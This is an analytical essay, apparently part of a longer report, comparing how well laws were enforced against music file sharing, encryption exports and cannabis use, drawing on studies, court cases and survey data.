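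Digital sales kept rising after traffic had recovered. The most likely reason is Spotify, a licensed streaming service launched in 2008 with a free version funded by advertising. In a survey two months after the law took effect, 60% of file sharers said they had stopped or cut down because of it. About half of those people were using free streaming instead, and 17% said they were buying more music than before. A year later, 56% of people who were sharing less than the previous year gave Spotify as a reason, and 34% gave the law.

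Streaming also complicates the traffic figures because it adds to them. If more people took it up in Sweden than in Norway and Finland, total traffic could have recovered while piracy stayed below its old level. The law may therefore have reduced piracy for longer than the table indicates. The trial of The Pirate Bay's operators around the same time probably also contributed to the initial fall.

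### The French warnings

France passed a law in 2009 that aimed to deter file sharers without suing many of them. An agency called Hadopi emailed a warning to the holder of an internet account used for illegal sharing, then sent a registered letter after a second offence. After a third within a year, it could refer the case to a judge, who could impose penalties including cutting off the account for up to a month.

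In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared music sales on iTunes in France and five other European countries from July 2008 to May 2011. They estimate that France's Hadopi law increased French sales by 22–25%. French sales began to rise relative to those in the other countries in March 2009, when Google searches for "Hadopi" rose sharply during the parliamentary debate. The law did not come into force until October 2009, and the agency enforcing it sent its first warnings in September 2010.

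The warnings themselves seem to have added nothing. A footnote in an earlier draft of the study, quoted by the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak, compared the six months before the warnings began with the six months after and found an effect close to zero. The published version omits this test. Perhaps everyone who was going to be frightened had already changed their behaviour, but the result would also make sense if something else had caused the rise in sales. TorrentFreak suggested that Spotify might have taken customers from iTunes in some of the comparison countries, which would have made France look better by comparison.

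The best evidence that the law reduced piracy comes from differences between genres. French sales rose by an estimated 30% for rap and hip-hop, which people pirated most, by 17% for rock and pop, and by 7% for classical, jazz, folk and Christian music. If general promotion of iTunes had caused the rise, it would probably have helped every genre about equally. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the same increase in all of them. The data came from the four largest record companies, and the industry's international trade body paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version, although the research was independent.

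*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) draws on a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. On average, respondents thought that someone who downloaded illegally had a 36% chance of being caught, which is high. Those who gave higher estimates were not clearly less likely to use file-sharing networks, nor did they clearly use them less often.

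Arnold and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this. Since the first offence brings only a warning, someone who has never received one can start sharing and stop later if caught. In their model, the chance of detection therefore doesn't affect whether people start, though it should make them share less once they have. The agency had found an inexpensive way to contact millions of violators, but not to punish them. By the end of 2013 it had sent 2.4 million first warnings and 250,000 second ones, but fewer than 1,000 third ones, and only 54 cases had resulted in legal action.

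The agency also monitored only peer-to-peer networks, in which users copy files from each other. More respondents used unmonitored sources, such as direct download sites (30%), than peer-to-peer networks (22%). There was no sign in the sample as a whole that people were replacing peer-to-peer networks with unmonitored sources, but there was some sign of it among people with many friends who pirated. These people also tended to think that the risk of detection was lower.

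"No deterrence" is a somewhat stronger conclusion than these results support. In the simplest analysis, raising the perceived risk by ten percentage points made people about one point less likely to use the monitored networks. When Arnold and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that experience of file sharing had shaped people's beliefs about the risk, the estimated effect grew to about five points, but it also became more uncertain and was no longer statistically significant. The survey also compared only people living under the law, three years after sales had risen, so it could have missed a fear that affected everybody in 2009 and then faded.

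Arnold and colleagues attribute the extra iTunes sales to publicity that taught people about legal alternatives. Danaher and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the effects of education and fear, but note that the agency did not start its own campaign until mid-2010, long after sales had risen. Press coverage could have informed people earlier, so the timing does not rule out education. The two studies are compatible if the debate over the law made people think about where they got their music, and if the threat of punishment mattered little after that.

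### Licensed streaming and the return of the control point

The music industry had faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, when it worried about people copying records onto cassettes at home. It failed to get effective restrictions, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that recording television at home to watch later was lawful. By then the industry had introduced the compact disc, which sounded better, lasted longer, and initially could not be recorded onto. Rosenblatt and Singer argue that a better product, more than any legal victory, ended the dispute over home taping, and that streaming later did the same for file sharing.

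By one estimate, American copyright law took 12 years to settle around digital files, from Napster's launch to a 2011 ruling on online music storage. It had taken about 70 years each for records and radio and 18 for home taping, and it later took 17 for streaming and 8 for sites such as YouTube that host users' uploads. Each period ends with the last important statute or court decision, so it shows when the law stopped changing. People may have begun to obey the law long before or after that.

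Having a licence was not enough to make a service popular. Rhapsody, an American subscription service, had agreements with all the major labels by July 2002, more than a year before the RIAA sued its first file sharer. But it cost about $10 a month, and people mostly had to use it at a computer. Apple's iTunes store did better from 2003 by selling songs for 99 cents that were easy to transfer to an iPod. Smartphones and faster mobile networks then made it practical to stream music anywhere, and Spotify let people do so for free. Between 2011, when Spotify reached the United States, and 2016, streaming revenue there grew more than fivefold, while revenue from paid downloads fell by almost half.

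Streaming returned music distribution to companies with central servers. On Spotify, only copyright holders and their representatives can supply music. YouTube is closer to Napster in that anyone can upload a song, but the file goes onto YouTube's own servers, where software called Content ID compares it with a database of recordings. The copyright holder can block a match or take a share of the advertising revenue, an option that lets much of the unauthorised copying continue in return for payment from the platform.

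A platform's copyright duties depend on where it operates. American law requires it to remove infringing material when a copyright holder complains, but not to search for it. A 2019 European Union directive makes platforms responsible for licensing the copyrighted material their users upload. Rosenblatt and Singer report that the directive's main result has been higher payments to copyright holders. A government can enforce a duty like this against a few large companies, but it could not have collected royalties from tens of millions of Kazaa users.

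### Enforcement or a better product?

Music piracy declined relative to other kinds. Digital Trends' *Music piracy way down, study shows* reports on an analysis, done about ten years after Napster closed, of 10,000 of the most popular files on one BitTorrent tracker. Only 2.9% were music, while 35.2% were non-pornographic films. NBC Universal, a film and television company, paid for the analysis, and a share of popular files is weak evidence of how many people were still pirating music. Copyright also protected films, and Hollywood had also gone to court against file-sharing services, so the law alone does not easily explain the difference. Free and convenient music streaming is a more likely reason.

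Rosenblatt and Singer go too far when they say BitTorrent was too technical to be very widely used. The Pirate Bay counted connections from 25 million users in 2008. BitTorrent evidently suited many people until something more convenient came along, and many of them might have kept using it if Spotify had not existed.

The Swedish figures suggest that fear of the law pushed people to look for alternatives, and that many who found a good one did not go back. Spotify already existed when the law took effect, so some of the 56% who gave Spotify as their reason for sharing less may have tried it because of the law. The United States sued its file sharers before a comparable service was available, and more households were sharing music four years later.

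Enforcement against companies probably mattered more than enforcement against individuals. Rosenblatt and Singer concede in a footnote that existing law gave copyright holders the leverage to make YouTube and Spotify negotiate. Without that leverage, a company could have built something as convenient as Spotify and paid the labels nothing, much as Napster did. After the courts closed Napster, Grokster and LimeWire, people who wanted free music were left with services that were slower to search or harder to use. Part of Spotify's advantage over piracy therefore came from copyright law, which could still be enforced against companies even though it was nearly impossible to enforce against listeners.

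## Encryption export controls: software already published abroad

American export controls on encryption restricted only sending it abroad, and people could use encryption of any strength within the United States. Ordinary people therefore had almost nothing to comply with, whereas every American who downloaded unlicensed music from Kazaa personally broke the law. Those in a position to violate the encryption controls were mainly software companies and the programmers and academics who published code. The companies generally obeyed, but many of the programmers did not. By the end of 2000 the government had abandoned most of the controls.

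### Why software counted as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all the customers for encryption were governments and armed forces, so the United States put it on its Munitions List, along with tanks and body armour. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that the country had two systems of export control. The Commerce Department regulated goods with both civilian and military uses, mostly by broad category and destination. It took account of *foreign availability*, the existence of equivalent products outside the jurisdiction that restricts them. The State Department regulated munitions, and took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Munitions exporters needed a separate licence for each product and customer, and the State Department could refuse one even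 if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere.

The approval process was a poor fit for commercial software. It could take weeks or months, and software companies often sold through resellers who did not know the final buyer or did not want to name them. The definition of an export was also very broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it covered disclosing encryption software to a foreigner, so a researcher could in principle break the law by discussing new work at an American conference.

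In the 1970s, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, and papers on the subject multiplied. The NSA would have preferred to control this research and hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal restraints on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment. Nobody made a serious attempt to get Congress to restrict the use of encryption at home, so export law was the remaining means of control.

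### 40-bit and 56-bit keys

The controls limited the length of the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. If an encryption method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as many. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. With a 56-bit key, the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years, though an attacker with many faster machines could have cracked the message much sooner.

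In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The government's standard for sensitive unclassified data, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56 bits. American firms could export DES to some banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, but not to customers in general.

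A month's protection was not much use for product plans or personnel records. But even 40-bit encryption was a problem for the NSA, whose equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which intercepted messages to record. Diffie and Landau think 40-bit encryption on just a few per cent of the world's communications would have seriously obstructed that sorting. The controls could therefore be useful to the NSA even if any determined person could get strong encryption, as long as most people didn't bother.

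### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, recalls hurrying to release it because a Senate bill called for communications systems to let the government obtain the plain text of messages. In June 1991 somebody posted PGP to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and it was soon in use abroad. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put it on the Internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

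Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. He thought the publicity made PGP more popular, and by 1994 he was calling it the most widely used email encryption software in the world. But the investigation also frightened people. Zimmermann left one American contributor, Hal Finney, out of the preface's acknowledgements, and later explained in a footnote that it had not been safe to name someone within reach of US prosecutors.

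During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan. Zimmermann reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The foreword warned that the State Department had not cleared the book for export, but international distributors apparently ignored the warning. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995), by a mathematician at the University of Bremen, describes turning the book back into software.

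The *PGP FAQ* describes an "international" version built from code that someone had exported illegally, without waiting for a book. By 1997 the legal method of exporting code in print was well established. In *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Antonomasia (1997) reported that PGP's publisher had printed the code of version 5.0, and that people had legally taken copies to Europe and scanned them.

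Prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging anybody or giving a reason. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in McCullagh, 1996, *Zimmermann case is dropped*). Zimmermann's lawyer also warned in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996) that exporting encryption software was still illegal. He suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export or that the controls were unconstitutional. Diffie and Landau suspect that the MIT Press book had something to do with the decision. None of these explanations is that there were too many offenders to prosecute.

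### Karn and Bernstein

Phil Karn, an engineer, tested the distinction between paper and disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code for several strong encryption methods. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article". Karn mocked the distinction, since people abroad could type in the code from the book.

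Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions about what to classify as a munition. He also rejected Karn's free speech claim under the First Amendment and his due process claim under the Fifth. Karn had argued that the code was already widely available abroad, but Richey treated this as a foreign policy dispute that a court should not settle.

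While Karn was appealing, the government moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, so the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court (*Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997). The case was still pending there in January 2000, when new rules effectively lifted the restrictions on exporting published source code, and Karn agreed to let the court dismiss it as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn, 2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted", though he had not won a ruling.

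Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. Judge Marilyn Patel held in 1996 that source code was speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version of the rules. On 6 May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and faced no firm deadlines, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought that most people used source code to protect their communications rather than to express ideas, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

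On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The January 2000 rules came out before the rehearing could take place, and the court sent the case back to Patel. The Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his program online. He continued to challenge what was left of the rules, but at a hearing in October 2002 the government's lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) records that Patel relied on those promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. Bernstein could return to court if there was "a concrete threat of enforcement" against him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the legal ground as lack of standing, meaning that he no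 longer had a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue, although people often describe the case as moot.

A third plaintiff, the law professor Peter Junger, obtained a lasting appellate ruling in April 2000, when the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court left open whether national security could justify the controls. The government never had to defend them before the Supreme Court, and no appeals court decision striking them down remained in force.

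### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House tried a different approach, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key, much stronger than those in most commercial products. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called *key escrow*. Two agencies would each hold half of the copy and combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. Every encrypted call would carry a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, that let officials find the right key.

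Using the Clipper chip was voluntary, but the government hoped to make it the standard by buying large numbers of Clipper phones itself. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, report that only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable, and that 80% of Americans opposed it in a March 1994 poll. Companies did not want to sell products to which the American government held the keys, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose one. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could get around the access field by trial and error and have strong encryption without the government being able to listen. Hardly anyone adopted Clipper. Because no law required its use, the attempt to create a control point failed without anyone having to break a rule.

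Officials next offered looser export limits to companies that built in escrow themselves, with private firms holding the keys. Customers abroad were even less likely than Americans to want this. In 1997 the European Commission rejected the American proposals as bad for privacy and growth, and probably ineffective.

### How the rules loosened

The limits on exports changed in stages.

| Date | What American firms could export |
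|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit products using two approved methods, with faster approval |
| Late 1996 | Products of any key length if the keys were recoverable; 56-bit products for two years if the firm promised to develop key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise; any key length to certain users, such as insurers and American firms' subsidiaries |
| January 2000 | Retail products of any key length; published source code, if the publisher notified the government |
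| October 2000 | Most products to 23 countries, including all EU members, generally without a 30-day wait |

The 1998 change came too late to satisfy many customers, who by then expected 128-bit keys. Stronger encryption cost no more to run, so they saw no reason to accept shorter keys.

When the government relaxed its controls in 2000, it still banned exports to seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. It also kept a technical review before sale, reports after export, and licences for selling strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Products for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, and Diffie and Landau point out that national networks were the main target of American eavesdropping.

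### Why the government gave way

Opponents of the controls mostly argued that strong encryption was already available abroad. The best evidence is a 1999 survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* lists 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES, and many others used DES. The foreign products the researchers had obtained were, on average, about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research.

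But a list of products does not show how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues also describe a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets. A foreign product in their own survey supports this finding. Baltimore Technologies, based in London and Dublin, sold a program that redirected web traffic through its own 128-bit encryption because export versions of some browsers were limited to 40 bits. There would have been little demand for it if foreign customers had stopped using American browsers.

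The timing also suggests that foreign availability was not enough by itself to end the controls. PGP circulated abroad from 1991, but the main restrictions lasted until 2000. Munitions law did not require officials to consider foreign availability, and when the Commerce Department took over in 1996, the government exempted encryption from the department's usual foreign-availability rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the controls futile because anyone could download source code for strong encryption from sites abroad. But most people don't build their own security software from source code, so the controls could still affect what they used.

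Commercial demand for encryption grew a great deal in the late 1990s because online shops and banks needed it, and the controls were helping foreign companies sell it. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European market for Internet banking software. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate was, but it gave American companies a strong argument in Congress.

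A bill to relax the controls, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, eventually had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member voted. By summer 1999, five committees had approved versions of it, though two of those versions would still have allowed strict controls. The administration announced its new policy in September, before the full House could vote. Diffie and Landau argue that by changing the regulations itself, the government avoided the permanent loss of control that a new law would have brought. They also note that Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change, was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

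There were other pressures to relax the controls. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would not be secure enough unless companies could also sell secure versions abroad. The intelligence agencies became less eager to defend the controls because officials had increasingly justified them as a way to catch criminals, and their proposals had moved towards what the police wanted. The government also risked losing the *Bernstein* case.

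European policy influenced American export controls mainly near the end. In 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to agree that mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits should be free of controls, which implied that they would restrict anything stronger. But each country could still decide for itself, and revelations about ECHELON, an American-led eavesdropping network, made Europeans much less willing to cooperate. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls among its members and close partners. That decision explains why the United States loosened its rules again in July, but not the larger change it had announced in September 1999.

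Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and alter, weakened the controls more fundamentally, because the rules assumed that an identifiable company made and sold each program. If an American group published an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could add encryption themselves, and American export law did not apply to their work. Diffie and Landau say, without giving figures, that compliance among people who published encryption code was low and that most researchers ignored the law.

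### Forty years of success

Diffie and Landau nevertheless conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Both were critics of the controls, and Diffie had testified against Clipper, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the policy's success.

Saying the controls worked for forty years is still somewhat generous. For much of that time, encryption had few civilian customers at home or abroad, so the law was preventing sales that hardly anyone wanted to make. Like the early whaling quotas, it was probably widely obeyed but had little effect. The harder test began in the late 1970s, when businesses had a published encryption standard and academics were inventing new methods.

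The controls did well in that test for at least a decade. They also affected products sold inside the United States, where they formally restricted nothing. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the worse one. Adding security to a finished product was also difficult. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption, or none, to everybody. The 1996 government study accepted that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Low demand was also partly responsible, since more companies would have paid for two versions if Americans had asked for better security.

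The government could enforce the export controls through large companies, which had offices, products and reputations to lose. These companies kept complying until the government changed the rules. Vague rules probably made them and others more cautious than the law required. John Gilmore of EFF complained in 1994 that the government benefited from the uncertainty, because people who had the right to export encryption were afraid to exercise it. The companies' compliance also helped end the policy, because only companies that complied were losing sales and had a reason to lobby Congress.

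One illegal export of published software was enough to supply the rest of the world, whereas in the crowding models an enforcer can tolerate some violations as long as most people obey. As with the published weights of an AI model, nobody could recall the copies, so even 99% compliance would not have kept PGP in the United States. The people who then used it abroad were not breaking American export law, so its spread did not give prosecutors more offenders to pursue. Researchers may have violated the rules en masse in the 1990s, but the government lost control of strong encryption mainly because people could get it without going through an American company.

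Engineers had built support for weak keys into their products to satisfy the export controls, and some servers still accepted those keys 15 years after the government stopped requiring them. In 2015, researchers discovered two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked browsers and websites into using the weak keys. FREAK exploited 512-bit public keys, which an attacker could crack within hours because public-key methods need far more bits than symmetric ciphers for the same protection.

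## Cannabis: when enforcers and voters withdraw support

The ban on cannabis, which American law calls marijuana, applied to everyone, whereas the encryption controls required almost nothing of ordinary Americans. Tens of millions of people broke the ban for decades. It stayed in force through the years when teenage use was highest, and arrests under it peaked in 2007. States began to legalise recreational use only in 2012, when about half of the public supported doing so.

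### Use, arrests and public opinion since 1969

The table compares the share of adults who told Gallup they had tried cannabis, the number of marijuana arrests, and the share who told Gallup they favoured legalisation. The latest figure for use comes from The Marijuana Herald's *Gallup Poll* (2024), the arrest figures up to 2023 are FBI estimates compiled by Drug Policy Facts, and the opinion figures come from Cerda and Gramlich (2026), *10 facts about Americans and marijuana*.

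| Year | Had ever tried it | Arrests | Favoured legalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 4% | – | 12% |
| 1977 | 24% | – | 28% |
| 1980 | – | 401,982 | 25% |
| 1985 | 33% | – | 23% |
| 1990 | – | 326,850 | – |
| 2000 | – | 734,497 | 31% |
| 2010 | – | 853,839 | 46% |
| 2013 | 38% | 693,482 | 58% |
| 2018 | – | 663,367 | 66% |
| 2023 | – | 240,361 | 70% |
| 2024 | 47% | over 204,000 | 68% |
| 2025 | – | at least 218,152 | 64% |

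The last two arrest figures come from NORML, which campaigns for legalisation and takes them from FBI data. They are counts, not national estimates, and about 13% of police agencies sent in no data for 2025, so the small rise that year may not be real. The FBI also changed its methods in 2021. The FBI's *Persons Arrested* explains that the arrest total includes people who only received a citation or a summons.

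Between 1985 and 2013, the share of adults who had tried cannabis rose by 5 percentage points, while support for legalisation rose by 35. Growth in the number of people who had broken the law can therefore explain only a small part of the change in opinion. Having ever tried cannabis is a crude measure, since it includes people who smoked once in college, but current use explains the change no better. In Monitoring the Future, an annual federally funded survey of school pupils, past-month use among final-year students peaked at 37% in 1978, when most voters wanted to keep the ban. It fell to 12% by 1992, with the ban still in force, and was back up to only 23% in 2013.

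The number of users did not overwhelm the police either. Annual arrests rose from about 327,000 in 1990 to 873,000 in 2007, and nearly nine in ten of the 2007 arrests were for possession. About 25 million people used cannabis that year, so there were roughly three possession arrests for every 100 users. That risk was low for something many people did every week, but the police had kept up these arrests for years and could have continued.

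Arrests then fell by 72% between 2007 and 2023, although use was rising. Police were making fewer drug arrests of every kind, but marijuana's share of them also fell, from 47% to 28%. In 2024, 23% of adults had used cannabis in the past year, and there was about one recorded arrest for every 300 of these users. The chance of punishment fell much as the crowding model predicts, except that governments chose to reduce enforcement capacity.

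Public support may not last, either. Cannabis Business Times reports that it has fallen six points since 2023, and that among Republicans it fell from 55% to 40%. *Between 2023 and 2025, support for legal weed PLUMMETED in America* (2025), published by SAM, a group opposed to legalisation, treats this as proof that legalisation is not inevitable. That conclusion seems right, though "plummeted" is too strong. When Pew Research Center asked a more detailed question in January 2026, 55% favoured legal recreational use and another 33% favoured medical use only, shares that had barely moved since 2019.

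### How enforcers withdrew

The retreat began in the states. Oregon replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts with a fine in 1973, and ten more states had relaxed their laws by 1978. Then the movement stalled, and Alaskans voted in 1990 to make possession a crime again. California voters allowed medical use in 1996, and Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use in 2012. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia allowed recreational use, and only Idaho and Kansas had no medical programme of any kind.

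Some cities and counties stopped enforcing state cannabis law before their states changed it. Seattle voters told the police in 2003 to treat adult possession as their lowest priority. In 2014 the district attorney in Brooklyn stopped prosecuting most low-level possession cases, and in 2017 Harris County, which includes Houston, began offering offenders a class instead of arrest. Such policies are easy to start but fragile. Texas has sued several cities that told their officers not to make possession arrests.

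States are in a stronger position against the federal government. Federal law still forbids cannabis everywhere, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress can punish even a patient who grows it at home in a state that allows it. But under the *anti-commandeering* rule, Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court applied the rule to strike down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, it held that Congress cannot stop a state from repealing its own ban. So a state can legalise cannabis under its own law and keep its police out of federal enforcement, though residents who grow or possess the drug still commit federal crimes.

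The federal government has never had the staff to enforce its cannabis ban alone. The Drug Enforcement Administration has fewer than 5,000 special agents, while state and local forces have roughly 700,000 officers. When a state stops using its police to enforce the ban, it removes nearly all enforcement capacity within its borders, even though the federal law is unchanged. Federal courts sentenced people in 383 marijuana trafficking cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 995 in 2021, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission.

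Federal officials could still have prosecuted some licensed shops, which advertise their addresses, to deter the rest, but they mostly chose not to. A 2009 Justice Department memo discouraged prosecutors from spending resources on patients who were clearly obeying state medical laws. A second memo, in 2011, stressed that this did not protect large commercial growers. A third, the Cole memo of 2013, extended the tolerance to recreational sales if the state regulated them well enough to keep cannabis away from children, gangs and other states. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew all of this guidance in January 2018 and left the decision to local federal prosecutors. No wave of prosecutions followed, but the reversal showed that a memo gives little protection, because one official can cancel it in a day.

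Congress provided firmer protection by barring the Justice Department, in every budget since the 2015 fiscal year, from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that courts have read this as a ban on prosecuting people who comply with those laws. The spending restriction doesn't cover recreational cannabis or make any marijuana legal under federal law. If Congress failed to renew it, prosecutors could in principle charge people for what they did while it was in force.

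### Who still got arrested

When police arrest about three in every 100 users a year, they have a great deal of choice about whom to arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union (2020) found in *A Tale of Two Countries* that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for marijuana possession in 2018, although the two groups used it at similar rates. The gap existed in every state.

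The racial gap in marijuana arrests may have causes other than biased officers. Ramchand, Pacula and Iguchi (2006), in *Racial differences in marijuana-users' risk of arrest in the United States*, found that Black users were about twice as likely as white users to buy outdoors and three times as likely to buy from a stranger, which makes them easier to catch. Police also patrol some neighbourhoods much more heavily than others. Even an unprejudiced officer who arrested whoever was easiest to find would have punished one group far more than another for the same conduct.

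Legalisation has reduced the number of people exposed to this risk, but has made the risk depend on where people live. NORML's *60 Percent of All Marijuana Arrests Nationwide Occurred in These Ten States* (2026) counts 28,943 possession arrests in Texas in 2025 and 16 in Vermont. Per person, the Texas rate was more than 30 times as high. Arrests have held steady or risen in many states that still prohibit cannabis, and Louisiana increased some of its penalties in 2026. Legalisation does not always bring arrests close to zero. Police in Illinois, which legalised recreational use in 2019, made 5,731 possession arrests in 2025.

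Voters seem to have noticed the unfairness. In a 2024 Pew survey, 42% of adults thought that legalising recreational use made the criminal justice system fairer, and 18% thought it made it less fair.

### Whether the ban reduced use

*Decriminalisation* removes criminal penalties for possessing small amounts but leaves selling a crime, so it is a fairly direct test of whether those penalties deter users. Johnston, O'Malley and Bachman (1981), in *Marijuana Decriminalization*, compared final-year school students in states that had changed their laws in the 1970s with students elsewhere and found no effect on use. Pacula, Chriqui and King (2003), in a paper also called *Marijuana Decriminalization*, weakened this evidence by pointing out that many supposedly criminalising states had reduced their penalties too, so the two groups of states differed less than researchers had assumed.

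*Cannabis decriminalization* (Grucza, Vuolo and colleagues, 2018), a later study, found a clearer contrast between arrests and use in five states that decriminalized cannabis between 2008 and 2014, including Massachusetts and Maryland. Drug arrests of young people fell by about 75%, and arrests of adults fell by a similar amount, but the share of young people who had used cannabis in the past month did not rise. In those states, the criminal penalty for possession had apparently done little to deter use, at least among teenagers and over a few years.

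There is still a good argument that prohibition as a whole suppressed use, mainly through its effect on sellers. Illegal growers have to work in hiding, keep their operations small and pay people to risk prison, which raises the price. Kilmer, Caulkins and colleagues (2010) predicted in *Altered State?*, a RAND study, that full legalisation in California would cut the price before tax by more than 80%. Decriminalisation leaves these costs in place, so we can infer little from it about what happens once companies can grow the plant in greenhouses and advertise it.

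*Changes in self-reported cannabis use in the United States from 1979 to 2022* (Caulkins, 2024) estimates that the number of people using cannabis daily or nearly every day rose from under 1 million in 1992 to 17.7 million in 2022, when it exceeded the number who drank alcohol that often. Use fell in the 1980s, when laws were stricter, and rose as they loosened. Semafor's *More Americans are smoking pot, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 17% of adults now smoke cannabis, up from 7% in 2013.

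Some of this growth came before any state had legalised recreational use, and people may be more willing to admit to something that is no longer a crime. The same change in attitudes could also have caused both the new laws and the extra use. *Impacts of recreational cannabis legalization on cannabis use* (Zellers, Ross and colleagues, 2023) addressed part of this problem by comparing twins. Those living in states with legal recreational cannabis used it about 20% more often than their twins in states without it, a difference that is hard to attribute to upbringing or genes. Among teenagers in their final year of school, however, past-month use fell from 23% in 2013 to 16% in 2024, the period when most of the legal shops opened.

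Critics of legalisation are therefore probably right that the ban held down heavy use among adults. It seems to have done so by making cannabis expensive and inconvenient to buy, much more than by frightening buyers.

### Licensed shops and illegal sellers

When states legalised recreational cannabis, they replaced the ban with rules for businesses. Growers and shops need a licence, laboratories test the product, customers must be at least 21, and the state collects a tax. Each licensed shop is a control point that regulators lacked under prohibition. It has an address and an expensive licence to lose, so a regulator has a realistic chance of making it check customers' ages. By 2024 there were nearly 15,000 dispensaries, and 79% of Americans lived in a county with at least one.

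Nobody has to buy from licensed sellers, however. California is the largest example. Its voters legalised recreational use in 2016, and shops opened in January 2018. *California Cannabis Market Outlook* (ERA Economics, 2025), a report for the state's regulator, estimated that licensed farms produced 1.4 million pounds of cannabis in 2024 and unlicensed farms produced 11.4 million. It also estimated that licensed sellers supplied only about 40% of what Californians consumed. These figures are uncertain because people conceal illegal trade, but even a large error would leave the illegal market bigger than the legal one.

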